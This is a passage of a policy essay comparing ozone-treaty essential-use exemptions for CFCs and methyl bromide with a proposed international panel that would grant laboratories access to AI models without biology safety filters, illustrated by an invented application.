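China's nomination for 2013 included CFCs for inhalers that contained traditional Chinese medicines. Like every applicant, China had to explain which alternatives it had investigated and why they were inadequate. After talks in July 2012, it sent the medical committee more information.

Helen Tope, the committee's co-chair, told the parties that traditional Chinese medicine had its own rationale, which the methods of modern medicine could not test. The committee therefore asked for a narrower comparison showing whether asthma patients did better with the CFC inhalers than with the same kind of medicine in a form that needed no CFCs. China had supplied no evidence that they did. The committee concluded that the inhalers were not essential and that it could not recommend CFCs for them. It suggested that China could give patients time to switch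 by using some of the CFCs authorised for its other inhalers.

When the parties met in Geneva that November, China replied that a refusal would hurt Chinese companies and communities and asked them to reconsider, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–16 November 2012* (2012). China also gave them new information about patients in remote areas.

In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/3*, the parties authorised 388.82 tonnes for all of China's inhalers without specifying how much, if any, was for traditional medicines. In July, UNEP's *Draft decision on essential-use nominations for controlled substances for 2013* (2012) had listed two possible totals, 395.82 and 386.82 tonnes. If the nine-tonne difference was for the disputed inhalers, the parties authorised two of those nine tonnes, though this is only an inference from the arithmetic.

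The parties also told China that if it asked again, it should provide more evidence that the remote areas had no alternatives and describe its efforts to end the use. A year later they cut China's total to 235.05 tonnes. The Ozone Secretariat text of that decision doesn't mention traditional medicines.

This result was reasonable. The committee applied the test strictly, and the parties may have allowed a small, temporary exception. They should have stated the amount, because other countries could not tell what China had received and so could not ask for equal treatment.

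### Russia's aerospace solvent

Russia's request for CFC-113, a solvent used in its aerospace industry, arrived on 15 April 2006, several weeks late. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/8*, TEAP's chemicals committee did not have enough time to review it in detail. After consulting Russia, TEAP still said that the parties might wish to grant a one-year exemption, and the parties allowed 150 tonnes for 2007. In return, they asked Russia to explain fully why the industry could not use existing alternatives, to consider a timetable for introducing new ones, and to look again at stocks of CFC-113 in other countries.

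Russia therefore got its first exemption before anyone had fully checked its case. It could at least show that its use had fallen from 241 tonnes in 2001 to 160 in 2006. TEAP and its committee then confirmed that no adequate alternative existed.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/14* allowed Russia 140 tonnes of the solvent for 2008, and 130 for 2009 if TEAP found no alternative that Russia could introduce by then. Russia agreed to host a small group of experts who would examine how it used the solvent and recommend proven replacements. By the time of the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/5*, Russia was cutting its use on a timetable it had worked out with the committee.

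| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes allowed | 150 | 140 | 130 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 85 | 75 |

In 2010 the committee called for greater efforts, and the parties repeated the call in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/5*. A year later the committee found that Russia's request met the essential-use test in principle, but in *Decision XXIII/3* the parties asked for a final phase-out plan with an end date and a limit of 75 tonnes in 2015. Russia's next nomination gave 2016 as the end date, according to *Decision XXIV/4*. The limit reached 75 tonnes on schedule, and in *Decision XXVI/3* the parties encouraged Russia to finish the phase-out by 2016.

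TEAP's experts probably helped, because they worked on the problem with Russian engineers rather than only assessing the application. But the yearly review doesn't seem to have made Russia cut its use faster. Russia's use fell by about 8 per cent a year between 2001 and 2006, and the amounts it was allowed fell at about the same rate between 2007 and 2015. The last uses of a chemical are often the hardest to replace, though.

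Some of the parties' requests became a formality. In all eight of their decisions, including the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/3* for 2014, the parties asked Russia to look into buying CFC-113 from existing stocks abroad, but none of the decisions records a purchase.

### A laboratory asks for an unfiltered model

Suppose an AI treaty requires the virus filter on every advanced model and contains the strict exemption clause. A public laboratory that develops antiviral drugs wants a model without the filter.

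A similar process already exists without a treaty. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one model that Anthropic released in two forms in November 2026. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and hacking and is available to the general public. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, which is in effect an exemption from Fable's safeguards. Anthropic decides who gets it.

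In the treaty case, the laboratory's government would submit the request, and the panel would follow the 2004 calendar. The request below is invented for illustration.

In its application of 24 January 2028, the laboratory asks to let 40 researchers use one model without its biology filter throughout 2029. They are developing drugs against a virus that kills several thousand people a year. The filtered version of the model refused 180 of 1,000 questions taken from the laboratory's past work. Each researcher will have a personal login, and the laboratory will record every question.

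On 7 March the panel sends back five questions:

1. Can other filtered models answer the 180 questions?
2. Which researchers need the answers, and for which project?
3. Has the developer tried adjusting its filter to let these questions through?
4. Who will read the records, and how often?
5. When will the laboratory no longer need the exemption?

By 28 March the laboratory has answered the last three. The developer tried to adjust the filter, but every version that let the questions through also let dangerous ones through. The laboratory's safety officer will read the records every week, and the work should be finished by June 2029. The laboratory hasn't tested other models because it has no contract with their developers. In April the panel classifies the request as "unable to assess" and names the missing test.

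During the July talks, the government arranges access to two other filtered models, which answer 120 of the 180 questions. The remaining 60 all come from one project of 12 researchers.

> **Finding, 5 October 2028.** The panel recommends that 12 of the 40 researchers should have access to the model without its biology filter from 1 January to 30 June 2029. Their project is necessary for health, and all three filtered models refused to answer 60 of its questions. Two panel members repeated the test on 20 of these and got the same refusals. The panel does not recommend access for the other 28, because at least one filtered model answered every question from their work. One of the panel's 20 members would refuse the whole request, because the safety officer works for the laboratory and might hesitate to report a colleague.

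In November the parties approve the exemption on these conditions:

- The model stays on the developer's servers, and its hacking safeguards stay on.
- A reviewer from outside the laboratory reads the records every week.
- The developer can cut off access within an hour.
- Every month the laboratory reports the number of users, the number of questions, and how many of them the filter would have blocked.
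- The exemption expires on 30 June 2029, or earlier if a filtered model can answer the 60 questions. It does not renew automatically.

The panel asked only what the unfiltered model could do that a filtered one could not, so it didn't have to predict whether the drug research would succeed. The medical committee made a similar comparison between China's inhalers and other forms of the same medicine.

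The monthly report is weaker than the equivalent report for ozone-depleting substances, because counting questions doesn't measure harm the way counting tonnes does. One answer could be more dangerous than 10,000 others, and the researcher will still know it after the exemption expires. So the panel has to be stricter about who gets access than about how many questions they ask.

Anthropic's arrangement has advantages over this procedure, because a developer can decide much faster than governments can and knows its model better than any outsider. But a developer also has a commercial interest in approving customers. And if every developer sets its own standard, a laboratory that one developer refuses can try another. A treaty could keep the speed by letting developers approve users under rules that the panel writes and checks.

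### Where the process breaks down

Russia's nine years of exemptions show how a temporary permission can be renewed repeatedly. Each renewal looks reasonable because little has changed since the last one. The parties did not ask for an end date until five years after granting the first exemption. An AI panel should require an end date in the first application, and each renewal should cover fewer users than the last. Some people with a real need would lose access under these rules. When the parties asked Russia for a date, their own experts still thought it had no feasible alternative, and forcing Russia to name an early date in 2006 might only have produced a false promise.

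An AI panel could also receive far more requests than it can check. Nominations to the methyl bromide committee fell from 143 at the start to eight by 2012, but demand for unfiltered AI models may grow. If 2,000 laboratories and hospitals applied in a year and each application took three days to review, the panel would need 6,000 working days, or a year's work from about 27 full-time reviewers.

National authorities could decide cases under common rules, while the panel rechecked a random 100 of them. The rechecks would take 300 days of reviewers' time, which is the work of fewer than two reviewers. But countries would apply the rules differently, and the panel would miss most mistakes. If 40 of the 2,000 approvals were bad, the panel would catch about two by checking 100. It should probably check every request involving the most dangerous viruses and sample the rest.

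Some applicants will refuse to show their evidence. A drug company won't want rivals to see its questions, and a defence laboratory may not be allowed to share them. The panel could send two or three members with security clearance to read the file on site, as Russia let experts examine its use of CFC-113, and publish only their conclusion. Clearances and travel cost money, and the other members would have to trust colleagues whose evidence they can't see. If an applicant won't admit even these readers, the panel should answer "unable to assess", though some legitimate defence research would then go without an exemption.

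Powerful countries can also get more than the experts recommend. In 2013 the methyl bromide committee recommended 277 of the 374 tonnes the United States wanted for strawberries. The total American allowance for 2015 was so large that the parties must have granted the strawberry request in full. The request had some justification, because it was not yet clear whether state and local authorities would let growers use the main alternative at higher doses. But American companies held 627 tonnes in stock, more than the country had requested for the year.

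The parties should remain free to overrule an AI panel, because the decision is theirs. But they could agree to publish their reasons whenever they grant more than the panel recommends, and to let the extra part expire after six months. This would embarrass a government with a weak case but wouldn't stop one that was determined to get its exemption. A country with leading AI developers might also see the rule as aimed at it and refuse to join.

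The schedule is the easiest of these problems to fix. The laboratory in the example waited more than 11 months for access to one model. At the pace of Anthropic's recent Mythos releases, a developer would release four or five more versions in that time. The panel should accept requests all year, give an answer within ten weeks, and let a small committee of governments approve it. The exemption could cover later versions of the same model if the developer tests each one and reports any new dangerous ability.

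Faster review needs permanent staff, because volunteers with other jobs can't meet every few weeks. Twelve reviewers at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $3 million a year, about three-fifths of the $4.9 million budget that the ozone treaty's parties approved for 2013. Faster review would also give applicants less time to argue back. The panel could make up for this by letting a refused applicant apply again as soon as it has new evidence, instead of making it wait until the following January.
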